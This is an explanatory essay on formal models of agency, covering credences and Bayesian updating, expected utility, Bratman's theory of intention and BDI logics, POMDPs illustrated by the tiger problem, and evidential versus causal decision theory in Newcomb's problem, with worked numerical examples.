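# Formal models of agency built from beliefs, conditional probabilities, utilities and intentions

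## What beliefs, utilities and intentions are in a formal model of an agent

Philosophers and computer scientists use "agent" to mean an entity that can weigh what to do and then do it, usually a person but sometimes a robot or a program. Formal models of agency describe an agent through a few kinds of internal state and rules that lead from those states to action. Beliefs are the agent's picture of how things are, and most quantitative models attach probabilities to them. Utilities are numbers for how much the agent values possible outcomes. Some models include only beliefs and utilities, while others add intentions, the plans an agent has settled on, as a separate kind of state. The best known model with intentions is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which dates from the late 1980s.

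### Credences, conditional probabilities and possible worlds

Take a traveller who is thinking about a flight in April and does not know whether a storm will stop it. She neither flatly believes nor flatly disbelieves that the flight will leave; she is fairly confident of it. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose her credences are these:

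| | The flight leaves | The flight does not leave |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| No storm | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The four numbers are non-negative and sum to 1. Her credence in any broader proposition is the sum of the numbers in the cells where it is true, so she believes to degree 0.83 that the flight will leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these requirements Probabilism and gives the best-known argument for them, which concerns bets. Someone with credence 0.75 that the flight will leave and 0.30 that it will not should apparently pay $75 for a slip worth $100 if it leaves, and $30 for a slip worth $100 if it does not. She would then have paid $105 for two slips that together are certain to return only $100. The argument assumes that confidence and willingness to bet go together, which is doubtful because a person who loathes gambling may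 be very confident and still refuse the bet. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties credence to action more loosely, as a measure of how willing someone is to act on a proposition to satisfy her preferences.

The conditional probability of A given B is P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B). The traveller's probability for a cancelled flight is 0.17, but given a storm it is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. She has this conditional credence before she learns anything about the weather. Suppose she then learns for certain that a storm is coming, and learns nothing else. Under the standard rule, conditionalisation, she sets the two "no storm" cells to zero and scales up the other two by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Her unconditional credence in a cancellation is now 0.75, the same as her earlier conditional credence given a storm.

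Each cell of the table covers many possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, including details the traveller has never thought about, and the actual world is one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* describes a sentence as necessarily true if it is true in every possible world and possibly true if it is true in at least one. Logicians who model agents also use possible worlds to represent belief without numbers. In their models, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds compatible with its beliefs. In some of these models a world also contains branching futures, so the same world has one branch on which the traveller flies and another on which she takes the train.

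### Utilities, expected utility and goals

Her credences do not determine where she would like to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes someone who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking, which is enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain. The ranking does not show how much more she likes one city than another.

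Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the distances by using chance. Their method is to offer her a lottery that pays a holiday in Cardiff with probability p and one in Amsterdam otherwise, and to find the p at which she is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed week in Bangkok. If p is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both scales carry the same information because the choice of zero and unit is free, much as it is for temperature. So "Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam" has no meaning, although it looks true on the second scale. The numbers also can't be used to compare people, since a second traveller with the same three utilities might love Cardiff while the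 first only finds it the least bad of the three.

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … . Suppose an agency sells a ticket that leads to Cardiff with probability 0.9 and to Amsterdam with probability 0.1. The ticket has a higher expected utility than Bangkok on both scales: 0.9 against 0.75 on the first, and 4.6 against 4 on the second. If Bangkok's utility on the first scale were 0.95, the cities would keep the same order, but Bangkok would be better than the ticket. A ranking alone therefore cannot guide risky choices. Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent prefers the option with the greatest expected utility. It remains the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), though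 critics challenge how it handles infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

A goal is coarser than a utility. It is a condition that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, such as being in Cardiff by Saturday night, and the agent either achieves it or does not. A utility function can imitate a goal by assigning 1 to every outcome in which the condition holds and 0 to the rest, but it then gives no credit for arriving on Sunday morning, even if that is nearly as good. In the literature on agents, "goal" sometimes means any desire and sometimes a desire that the agent has chosen to pursue.

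### Desires and intentions

The traveller can reasonably want to spend the second week of April in Cardiff and also want to spend it in Bangkok, but it would be unreasonable for her to intend both when she knows she cannot do both. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, makes the point with the example of an afternoon when he would like both to play basketball and to finish a paper.

His explanation starts from the purpose of intentions. People decide things in advance so that their activities fit together over time and fit with what others are doing, and intentions serve this purpose as parts of larger plans. A plan that could not succeed as a whole is useless for coordination. So an agent's intentions should, other things equal, all fit into a single plan that could be fully carried out if the agent's beliefs are true. A related principle, agglomeration, requires anyone who intends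 A and intends B to intend A and B together. Desires don't have to fit together in this way, and people can also desire things they cannot intend, such as sunshine in Cardiff.

An agent can also form an intention when her credences and utilities favour no option over another. Suppose the traveller considers the 7 a.m. and 9 a.m. trains to the airport equally good. She can still settle on the earlier one, set an alarm and tell a friend when to expect her. Her beliefs and the value she places on each train need not change when she settles on it. She has acquired an intention, which is a plan or outcome that she has settled on and is committed to achieving. Bratman also holds that the commitment should resist reconsideration, because an agent with limited time cannot reopen every question.

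Bratman himself supplied an awkward case for the consistency demand. A player works two video games at once, one with each hand, and knows that the machines are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Trying for both is sensible, since it raises the chance of hitting one. Bratman holds that the player does not intend to hit either target, but that a successful hit is still intentional because it comes from trying in the right way. The article on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the main reply, from Hugh McCann, that Bratman now needs an extra intention-like state for the trying. McCann thinks it would be simpler to grant that the player intends to hit each target and to accept that other considerations can outweigh the consistency demand. The same article describes more radical dissenters, some of whom still reduce intention to desire plus belief about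 means, while others regard the supposed requirements on intentions as a myth and think there are only ordinary reasons for acting one way or another.

McCann's reply weakens the contrast between intentions and desires but doesn't remove it. Even on his view, there is always some pressure against having incompatible intentions, but not against having incompatible desires. Having such intentions in the video games example offers a gain that could outweigh this pressure, but intending to travel to two cities at once offers none.

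### Deliberation and means-end reasoning

Once the traveller intends to go to Cardiff, her problem changes from choosing a city to working out how to get there. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) observed in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that two research traditions had each taken up half of practical reasoning. Decision theorists studied deliberation, asking how to weigh a given list of options. Means-end reasoning, the search for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal already adopted, was studied by AI researchers working on planning.

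Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in teaching material on agents, distinguish deliberation, which decides what state of affairs to achieve and produces intentions, from means-end reasoning, which decides how to achieve it and produces plans. This distinction is a little too neat, since people also deliberate about means. In the architecture of Bratman and colleagues, a means-end reasoner proposes several ways to achieve an intended end, and a deliberation process then weighs those that are compatible with existing plans. For someone who intends to read a certain book, the options might be going to the library or the bookshop. The result is a further intention, which also needs means.

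Meyer, Broersen and Herzig's *BDI Logics* (2015) illustrates this alternation with a trip to Paris. In autumn the traveller has only a desire to go next spring. Because the desire matters enough to him and he thinks the trip is feasible, he forms an intention to go, without yet settling the dates, transport or hotel. Over the following months he fixes a weekend, chooses the train over the plane and books a room. Later he picks the 7 a.m. train and decides to take the metro to the station. Each step is a choice, and both decision theory and the theory of intention deal with choices. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes choices or decisions as the mental events in which people form or revise their intentions.

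### Policies and Markov decision processes

Much of the AI literature models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has no separate component for intentions. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). For a traveller changing trains, the state might be the current station and time, the action might be boarding a particular train, and the transition probabilities would cover delays and missed connections. The model assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so the route by which she reached the station makes no difference. A policy maps the agent's current state or history to its next action. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards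 discounted. This is the same as maximising expected utility if that sum is the utility of the whole journey.

In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only noisy observations, so it keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the others look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into the wall at either end leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with credence one third in each non-goal square, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief state becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. The agent computes this by predicting where the move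 would have led and then, again, conditionalising on what it observed.

A policy differs from a plan in Bratman's sense. Kaelbling and colleagues want a mapping that specifies behaviour whatever happens, whereas the Paris traveller's plan is useful to him even though most of its details stay undecided for months.

### From decision theory to the BDI model

Decision theory in the tradition of Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern explains choice by beliefs and desires alone. Many philosophers of action likewise treated an intention as some combination of beliefs and desires. Bratman argued against this view in a series of papers and then in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans and as a third kind of state.

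Computer scientists took up the idea almost at once. In *Planning Agents*, John Pollock names PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in the year Bratman's book appeared, as the first implemented BDI architecture. Bratman published his own design with Israel and Pollack a year later. Logicians then split over Bratman's claim that intention can't be reduced to belief and desire. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990) defined intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action, which Meyer and colleagues call surprising in a formalisation of Bratman. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave intention equal status with belief, using worlds with branching futures. They later tried to connect this symbolic model to quantitative decision theory in *BDI Agents* (1995).

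The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is still in use. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, calls Bratman's planning theory the most commonly accepted theory of agency among multi-agent systems researchers, but complains that it offers too little on cognition and groups of agents. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes three things called BDI: a philosophical account of human planning, a family of logics, and a way of organising software. The success of one does not imply the success of the others.

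### Two questions about the model

To implement deliberation from these parts, a system would need a procedure that starts from credences, conditional probabilities and utilities, finds and weighs options, and forms an intention before the occasion for acting has passed. Bratman and colleagues thought that an idealised agent might compute at every instant which available course of action maximises expected utility, but that the world may change while a real agent is computing.

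Expected utility theory does not require an agent to reason towards goals. Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory* stresses that an agent can satisfy the theory without seeing herself as maximising anything, or even having the concept of expected utility. Arbital's *Utility function*, a reference page on AI alignment, adds that an agent's behaviour may be consistent with two different utility functions while the agent explicitly represents neither. For example, an engineer can compute the best policy for an MDP from its probabilities and rewards, load the resulting table of states and actions into a robot, and delete the rest. The robot then acts as an expected-utility maximiser would, but it only looks up each action in the table.

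## How conditional probabilities and utilities give an act its value

The engineer who fills in the robot's table has to calculate the probability of each state the robot might be in, given what it has observed, and then use those probabilities to calculate the value of each act. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate both calculations with a small POMDP, the tiger problem.

An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the door to the prize has a utility of 10, and opening the door to the tiger has a utility of −100. The agent can also listen, which has a utility of −1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Once it opens a door, the game starts again, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

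### Updating credences on evidence

The agent knows how likely each report is if the tiger is on the left. It needs the reverse, which is how likely the tiger is to be on the left given the report. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) · P(H) / P(E)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, because P(H|E) · P(E) and P(E|H) · P(H) both equal P(H and E). Suppose the agent starts with credence 0.5 in each side and hears the tiger on the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left and is heard there is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. The probability that it is on the right but is heard on the left is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The total probability of hearing it on the left is therefore 0.5, and the agent's new credence in "left" is 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85.

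The expected reward from opening the right-hand door is now 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −6.5. The agent is fairly sure where the tiger is, but the penalty for meeting it is ten times the size of the prize, so the agent does better to get another report, even though that also carries a penalty.

| Reports so far | Credence that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward from opening the right-hand door |
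|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, left, left | 0.99 | +9.4 |

Each report multiplies or divides the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. Two conflicting reports cancel out, so only the difference between the number of reports on each side matters.

An act's value also depends on what the agent can do afterwards. Suppose the agent has credence 0.97 in "left" and two moves remaining. If it opens the door now, it expects 6.7 from that move. The tiger then changes places, and the agent's best last move is to listen, which brings the expected total down to 5.7. If it listens now and opens the door only after a third agreeing report, it expects a total of about 6.6. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with two moves left, the best first move is to listen, whatever the agent's credence. When the game goes on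 indefinitely and later rewards count for less, the best policy is to listen until one side is two reports ahead. If listening were only 65% accurate, the agent would need to wait until one side was five reports ahead.

For any POMDP, the new belief state b′ after action a and observation o is

b′(s′) = P(o|s′, a) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o|a, b)

This generalizes the calculation from the four-squares example, and the sum is the prediction step. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the prediction changes nothing until the agent opens a door. An agent that skipped the prediction would then keep its credence of 0.97 about the tiger's position even after the tiger had moved. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, admit that an earlier version of their algorithm omitted this step and computed wrong credences whenever the state could change.

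### Jeffrey's formula

The agent's choice of door doesn't affect where the tiger is, so the same credence about its location applies to both choices. In many decisions, though, the probability of an outcome depends on the act. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are below, with the probability of passing or failing given each act in brackets.

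| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 (0.9) | −8 (0.1) |
| Doesn't study | 5 (0.2) | −2 (0.8) |

A student reasons that whether she is going to pass or fail, she will be happier not having studied, so she shouldn't study. She is using the principle of dominance, which recommends an act that has a better outcome in every possible state. The argument fails because studying changes how likely she is to pass.

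Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) allows for this by letting the probabilities vary with the act. The value of an act A is the sum, over its possible outcomes O, of the outcome's probability given the act times its utility:

V(A) = Σ P(O|A) · u(O)

Studying has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has a value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The formula has a practical advantage over methods that first divide the world into states independent of what the agent does. Suppose someone offers a choice between £10 for certain and a coin toss for £20 or nothing, and will toss the coin only if the other person accepts the gamble. It is hard to say what the independent states would be, since on one option the coin never lands. With Jeffrey's formula, a list of the outcomes of each act and their probabilities given that act is enough. (The agent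 does have to give each act some positive probability, which some theorists think a deliberating agent cannot do.)

Jeffrey's formula also treats acts like everything else the agent cares about. The utility of any proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. An act's value is therefore how much the agent would welcome the news that she will perform it. This works well for the student, since the news that she will study is good for the same reason that studying is a good idea.

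### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which an act is good news but seems to be a bad idea. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) brought it to philosophers' attention. A player sees a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that she would take both. She knows all this, wants only money, and is 99% confident that the forecast is right whichever choice she makes.

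| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is proportional to money, Jeffrey's formula gives one-boxing a value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and two-boxing a value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. One-boxing has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Yet in each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.

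The player who takes both boxes argues from dominance, as the student did. But studying influences whether the student passes, whereas the opaque box was full or empty before the player decided. Causal decision theorists conclude that P(O|A) is the wrong measure, because it reflects how far an act is evidence for an outcome, even if the act has no influence on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, another head on the next toss becomes more probable, although the first toss doesn't affect the second.

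In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing Jeffrey's conditional probability with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do A, then S would be the case". Schwarz illustrates the difference with a historical example. If we suppose that Germany *did* have nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped Hitler from using them, since he never did. If we suppose instead that Germany *had* acquired them, we conclude that he would probably have used them. Jeffrey's conditional probability corresponds to the first way of supposing and Stalnaker's conditional to the second.

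Let q be the player's credence that the million is in the box. It would be there with probability q whether she took one box or both. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she should take both boxes whatever q is.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's proposal in 1978, but it has trouble with chance. If nobody tosses a coin, perhaps it is neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, and then the probabilities of the two conditionals need not sum to 1. Lewis (1981) avoided such conditionals. He divided the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies completely how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. An act's expected utility is then

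EU(A) = Σ P(K) · u(K and A)

where K ranges over these hypotheses. The player needs only two of them: the million is there whatever she does, and the box is empty whatever she does. She weights both by her present credences, without conditioning on the act, and again two-boxing wins by 1,000.

### Evidential and causal decision theorists

Evidential decision theorists, who defend Jeffrey's formula, argue that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. If the only aim is money, they find it strange to call the second group the rational one. Causal decision theorists reply with Schwarz's comparison: people in business class are richer than people in economy, but nobody should buy a business-class ticket to become rich. On their view, the one-boxers got rich because the box in front of them was full. They effectively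 chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum.

That reply explains the difference in wealth but doesn't settle what to do about it. Two further arguments count against one-boxing. In the first, the player has a friend who knows what is in the opaque box and wants her to do well. The friend will advise her to take both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the player knows this without asking. If she takes one box, she goes against the advice she would get from anyone who knew the facts.

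The other argument, from Brian Skyrms, concerns free information. Suppose someone is about to show the player what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000 to stay ignorant. Once she has seen inside, her act is no longer evidence about the contents, so even on Jeffrey's formula she will take both boxes. A good predictor will have foreseen that and left the box empty, so the formula favours paying to stay ignorant. The same encyclopedia article cites a proof by Nielsen (2024) that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

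Some causal theorists partly agree with the one-boxers. They accept that a person who expects to meet such a predictor has good reason to become someone who takes one box, because that disposition would cause a favourable forecast. But they hold that taking one box is still irrational once the boxes are in place. Causal decision theory also has awkward cases. If Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will wait for him there, then the more the man inclines towards one city, the better the other looks, so thinking about either choice gives him a reason to switch.

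Less fanciful examples have the same structure. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. Each gets 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets 8 years. Suppose each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. By Jeffrey's formula, silence is better, because its expected sentence is 2.4 years and confession's is 4. Yet confessing gets each prisoner a shorter sentence whatever the other does.

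Schwarz's other example uses a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Suppose cancer has utility −10, smoking adds 1, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for others. Smoking then has a value of −7 and abstaining has a value of −2. Someone who believed the story and chose by these values would give up a pleasure merely to avoid evidence of a gene she either has or lacks.

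Evidential theorists have a good answer, the tickle defence. If the gene works through a desire to smoke, a person who notices the desire already has evidence that she carries the gene, and acting on the desire gives her no more. Given what she knows about her own desires, cancer is equally probable whether or not she smokes, so smoking is permissible under Jeffrey's formula. Ellery Eells extended the defence to Newcomb's problem, where the player's beliefs and desires are the common cause of her choice and the forecast. The defence depends on the player knowing enough about how she decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huttegger (2023) notes that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does.

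According to the reference article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of philosophers in a 2020 survey would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one. The dispute extends to theories of intention. In *Intention*, Bowen (2015) argues that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires, and that every intention aims at expected utility as Jeffrey's formula computes it. His examples support the first claim better than the second. A vegetarian who needs protein may intend to eat meat while wanting something else, but this is true whichever formula is used to calculate the meal's value.

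In most decisions the formulas agree, because an act is evidence for an outcome only to the extent that it helps cause it. In POMDPs they agree by construction. The agent chooses its action based on its past actions and observations, perhaps with some randomness, so the choice gives no further evidence about the hidden state to anyone who knows that history. The tickle defence is an attempt to show that the same condition holds for human choosers. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) explicitly makes the corresponding assumption that choosing an action amounts, at least approximately, to intervening on the world, before giving a causal reading to the transition probabilities he recovers from an agent's behaviour.

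### The separation of inference and control

In the tiger problem, the agent could work out its credence first and then look up what to do at that credence. Kaelbling and colleagues divide every POMDP agent this way. A state estimator computes the belief state from the previous belief state, the last action and the new observation. A policy then maps the belief state alone to an action. This is enough because the belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail about the past would improve its predictions or its expected reward.

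The policy is the solution to a new problem, the belief MDP, whose states are the belief states of the old one. The agent always knows which belief state it is in, so this problem has no hidden part. The reward for an action in belief state b is the average of the original rewards, weighted by b, and the best achievable value satisfies

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o|a, b) · V(b′) ]

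where γ is the discount on later rewards and b′ is the belief state after action a and observation o. The first sum is an ordinary expected utility, and the rest is the expected value of what the agent will be able to do next, including what it will have learned. Listening has a poor immediate reward and gets all its value from the second part.

Control theorists have a separation principle of the same kind for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. The best controller for such a system estimates the state and then acts as if the estimate were certainly correct. In the tiger problem, an agent that did this after one report suggesting the tiger is on the left would open the right-hand door, at an expected loss of 6.5. The linear case is special because the controller's actions don't affect how uncertain it will be later, so it never has reason to act to gain information. A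 POMDP agent often has such a reason, and it needs the whole probability distribution over states.

### Rosas's derivation of beliefs and desires

Fernando Rosas, who works on information theory and complex systems, has used these results to argue that beliefs and desires need not be assumed, because the division between them reflects the structure of a solution to a problem stated purely in terms of behaviour. The problem is to find the policy, from histories of actions and observations to next actions, that earns the most discounted reward. An optimal policy can always take the form of two modules, one that computes a Bayesian posterior and one that uses it to choose actions. Rosas identifies the posterior with the agent's beliefs. He locates desires in the second module because the reward function affects only that module.

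Rosas adds that the modules can change independently. If only the rewards change, only the control module needs revising, and if only the environment changes, only the inference module does. The first claim is right, but the second is too strong. Suppose the tiger game ends after one opening, and the agent's credence in "left" is 0.97. If its hearing is 85% accurate, another report is worthwhile, since it will either raise the expected reward to 9.4 or show that the agent should keep listening. If its hearing has failed, it should open the door at once. The credence and the rewards are the same in both cases, but the best act differs because the control module was computed from a model of what the agent could still learn.

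The argument also assumes a reward function, as Rosas acknowledges. It explains why desires can be separate from beliefs, but not why an agent has desires at all.

A good agent also doesn't necessarily contain the two modules. Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the optimal tiger policy to a small graph in which each report moves the agent one node to the left or right. To execute the policy, the agent only has to track its current node, without using any probabilities. The current node still carries the information that matters, since each node stands for a range of belief states. Nayebi asks when an agent must keep such information. The classical results don't settle this, because they show only that belief states are enough.

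Nayebi considers agents that bet on the results of action sequences. In the tiger problem, an agent that remembered only the latest report could not distinguish the history "left, left" from "right, right, right, left". Yet the next report will be "left" with probability 0.83 after the first history and 0.17 after the second. An agent that bets the same way after both wins half the time on average, while one that distinguishes them wins 83% of the time. Nayebi turns this into a general bound: an agent whose average shortfall is small enough must distinguish histories that call for confident and opposite bets. The agent need not be optimal, but the result covers only distinctions that the bets test. Simple bets also reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*,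 reach a related conclusion under stronger conditions, for agents that are optimal on a rich enough set of goals in an environment that can restart.

Chattopadhayay and Halder built the separation into a system. Their program computes the posterior and passes it to a language model, which chooses the action without seeing the reports. They wanted to remove a fault of models that read the whole record, which can choose differently after "left, left" than after "left, right, left, left", even though both justify the same credence. In 40 tiger games, the model did better with the computed posterior than with only the latest report or when it kept track of its beliefs in prose. The test required little planning, however, because the model was told to maximise expected *immediate* reward, which in this game already means listening at a credence of 0.85 and opening a door at 0.97.

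### Where the separation breaks down

The tiger problem has two hidden states, but a building with thirty rooms, each of which may or may not contain a tiger, has over a billion. Finding an exact optimal policy is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon, so nobody knows an efficient method for it, and over an infinite horizon no algorithm can solve every case. Olivos-Castillo (2024) identifies the computation needed for belief updating as a core obstacle to using POMDPs in robotics, and proposes agents that rationally approximate their inferences.

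An agent that can't compute everything has to decide what to keep track of, and this depends on what it wants. Estimating the tiger's age is worth the effort for someone who wants to sell the tiger, but not for someone who only wants the prize. The inference module then can't be designed without knowing the rewards, and beliefs are no longer independent of desires. Rosas suggests that motivated reasoning and wishful thinking may be reasonable responses to limited computation, and not only biases. That is more speculative, because choosing which questions to investigate is very different from choosing the answers.

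A wrong model can lead an agent to choose badly even with unlimited computation. Kaelbling and colleagues noticed that the belief MDP seems to reward an agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answered that the credences come from a correct model, so the expected rewards are the true ones. That answer doesn't apply when the model is wrong. Suppose the agent takes its hearing to be 85% accurate when it is really 65%. After two reports of "left", it has credence 0.97 that the tiger is on the left and expects a reward of 6.7 from opening the right-hand door. The evidence supports a credence of only about 0.78, at which the expected reward is −14.7. The agent's policy is optimal for the belief states it computes, but when it opens the door after two such reports, it finds the tiger more than one time in five.

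Other agents undermine the separation in a different way. In a POMDP, the environment's probabilities stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts. But suppose a rival predicts which door the agent will open and then places the tiger. The probability that the tiger is on the left now depends on the agent's policy, so the agent cannot finish its inference before deciding how to act. Its choice is also evidence about the tiger's location, which the choice doesn't cause. As in Newcomb's problem, the evidential and causal formulas can again give different answers.

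## How deliberation turns a decision tree into intentions

Expected utility formulas give each act a value but don't include intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1991) connected expected utility to intentions in *Deliberation and Its Role in the Formation of Intentions*. They start from a decision tree, a diagram of an agent's choices and the chance events that may follow them, with a payoff at the end of each path. They convert the tree into a set of possible worlds, then cut branches from those worlds until only the agent's chosen plan remains.

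The example concerns Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. He is sure to keep his seat if he stands again, and keeping it has a payoff of 200. Standing for the Senate instead has a payoff of 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses. Before choosing, he may commission an opinion poll on whether voters approve of the switch. He could also retire, but he doesn't seriously consider it.

### Worlds with branching futures

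Phil has yet to decide whether to stand for the Senate, and he doesn't know or control whether he would win. In the model, each world has a single past and a future that branches according to Phil's choices. Differences between worlds represent his uncertainty about the voters.

In a companion paper from the same year, Rao and Georgeff contrast this with Cohen and Levesque's model, in which each world is a single line of events. In that model, a world where Phil stands for the Senate differs from one where he doesn't in the same way that a world where he wins differs from one where he loses. The structure of the worlds doesn't show which difference is up to him.

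OPTIONAL(ψ) means ψ holds on at least one path from the present moment, and INEVITABLE(ψ) means it holds on all of them. Phil believes OPTIONAL(◇done(Sen)), where ◇ means "eventually", because in every world he considers possible there is a path on which he eventually stands for the Senate.

At any moment, three sets of worlds represent Phil's state of mind. The belief worlds are those he thinks might be actual, the goal worlds contain the futures he wants, and the intention worlds contain the futures he has committed to pursuing. As usual, Phil believes a proposition exactly when it is true in all his belief worlds. Goals and intentions are defined the same way, using the goal worlds and the intention worlds.

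### Splitting the tree into weighted worlds

Rao and Georgeff turn the tree into worlds by removing the chance events one at a time. For each state that a chance event can produce, they copy the tree, delete the event, and connect the branch directly to what follows that state. They repeat this until each copy contains only choices and payoffs. Phil's tree has two uncertainties, the poll result and the Senate election, so it becomes four worlds.

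The authors set the probability of a "yes" in the poll at 0.42. Suppose that Phil's credences over the four worlds are these:

| | He would win a Senate race | He would lose a Senate race |
|---|---|---|
| The poll would say yes | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| The poll would say no | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Each number is the product of the probabilities along the deleted chance branches. For example, the 0.24 in the first cell is the probability of a yes, 0.42, times Phil's probability of winning given a yes, which is 0.24 / 0.42, or about 0.57.

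The Senate election appears in three places in the tree, after no poll, after a yes and after a no. Rao and Georgeff split the tree by state (win or lose), not by where the election occurs. If they split each place separately, they would get eight worlds, including some in which Phil would win if he stood without a poll but lose if he took one first. Their method treats whether Phil would win as a fact about the voters, which the poll may help to reveal but cannot change. Someone who thought that a bad poll would itself reduce Phil's vote would have to give the outcomes different names in the tree. Each world settles what would happen on every option Phil has, so it works much like one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses.

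### Probabilities, payoffs and strong realism

Each belief world has a probability, and PROB(φ) ≥ α is true when the belief worlds in which φ holds have a total probability of at least α. So PROB(OPTIONAL(◇yes)) is 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42. The language expresses a bound on a conditional probability by multiplying both sides by the probability of the condition. "The probability of a win given a yes is at least 0.5" becomes "the probability of both is at least half the probability of a yes", which is true here because 0.24 is more than half of 0.42.

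Payoffs belong to paths in the goal worlds. PAYOFF(ψ) ≥ α is true when every path on which ψ holds, in every goal world, has a payoff of at least α. PAYOFF therefore gives a guaranteed minimum, which for standing for the Senate is 100, although the expected value without a poll is 180. The language can add PROB terms together or PAYOFF terms together, but it cannot multiply one by the other. Expected values must therefore be calculated on the tree, unless the payoffs are written in as fixed numbers.

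A sub-world is a world with some of its future branches removed and everything else unchanged. Phil's goal worlds are sub-worlds of his belief worlds, without the branch on which he retires, and his intention worlds are sub-worlds of his goal worlds. Rao and Georgeff require every belief world to have a goal world that is a sub-world of it, and every goal world to be a sub-world of some belief world. The same holds between goal worlds and intention worlds. Under this condition, which they call strong realism, Phil can intend an option only if he has it as a goal and believes it is open to him. If no belief world contains a path on which he stands for president, he can't intend to do so.

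The probabilities must also sum to 1 over the belief worlds. They must be the same from the standpoint of each of those worlds, so Phil is always certain what his own credences are.

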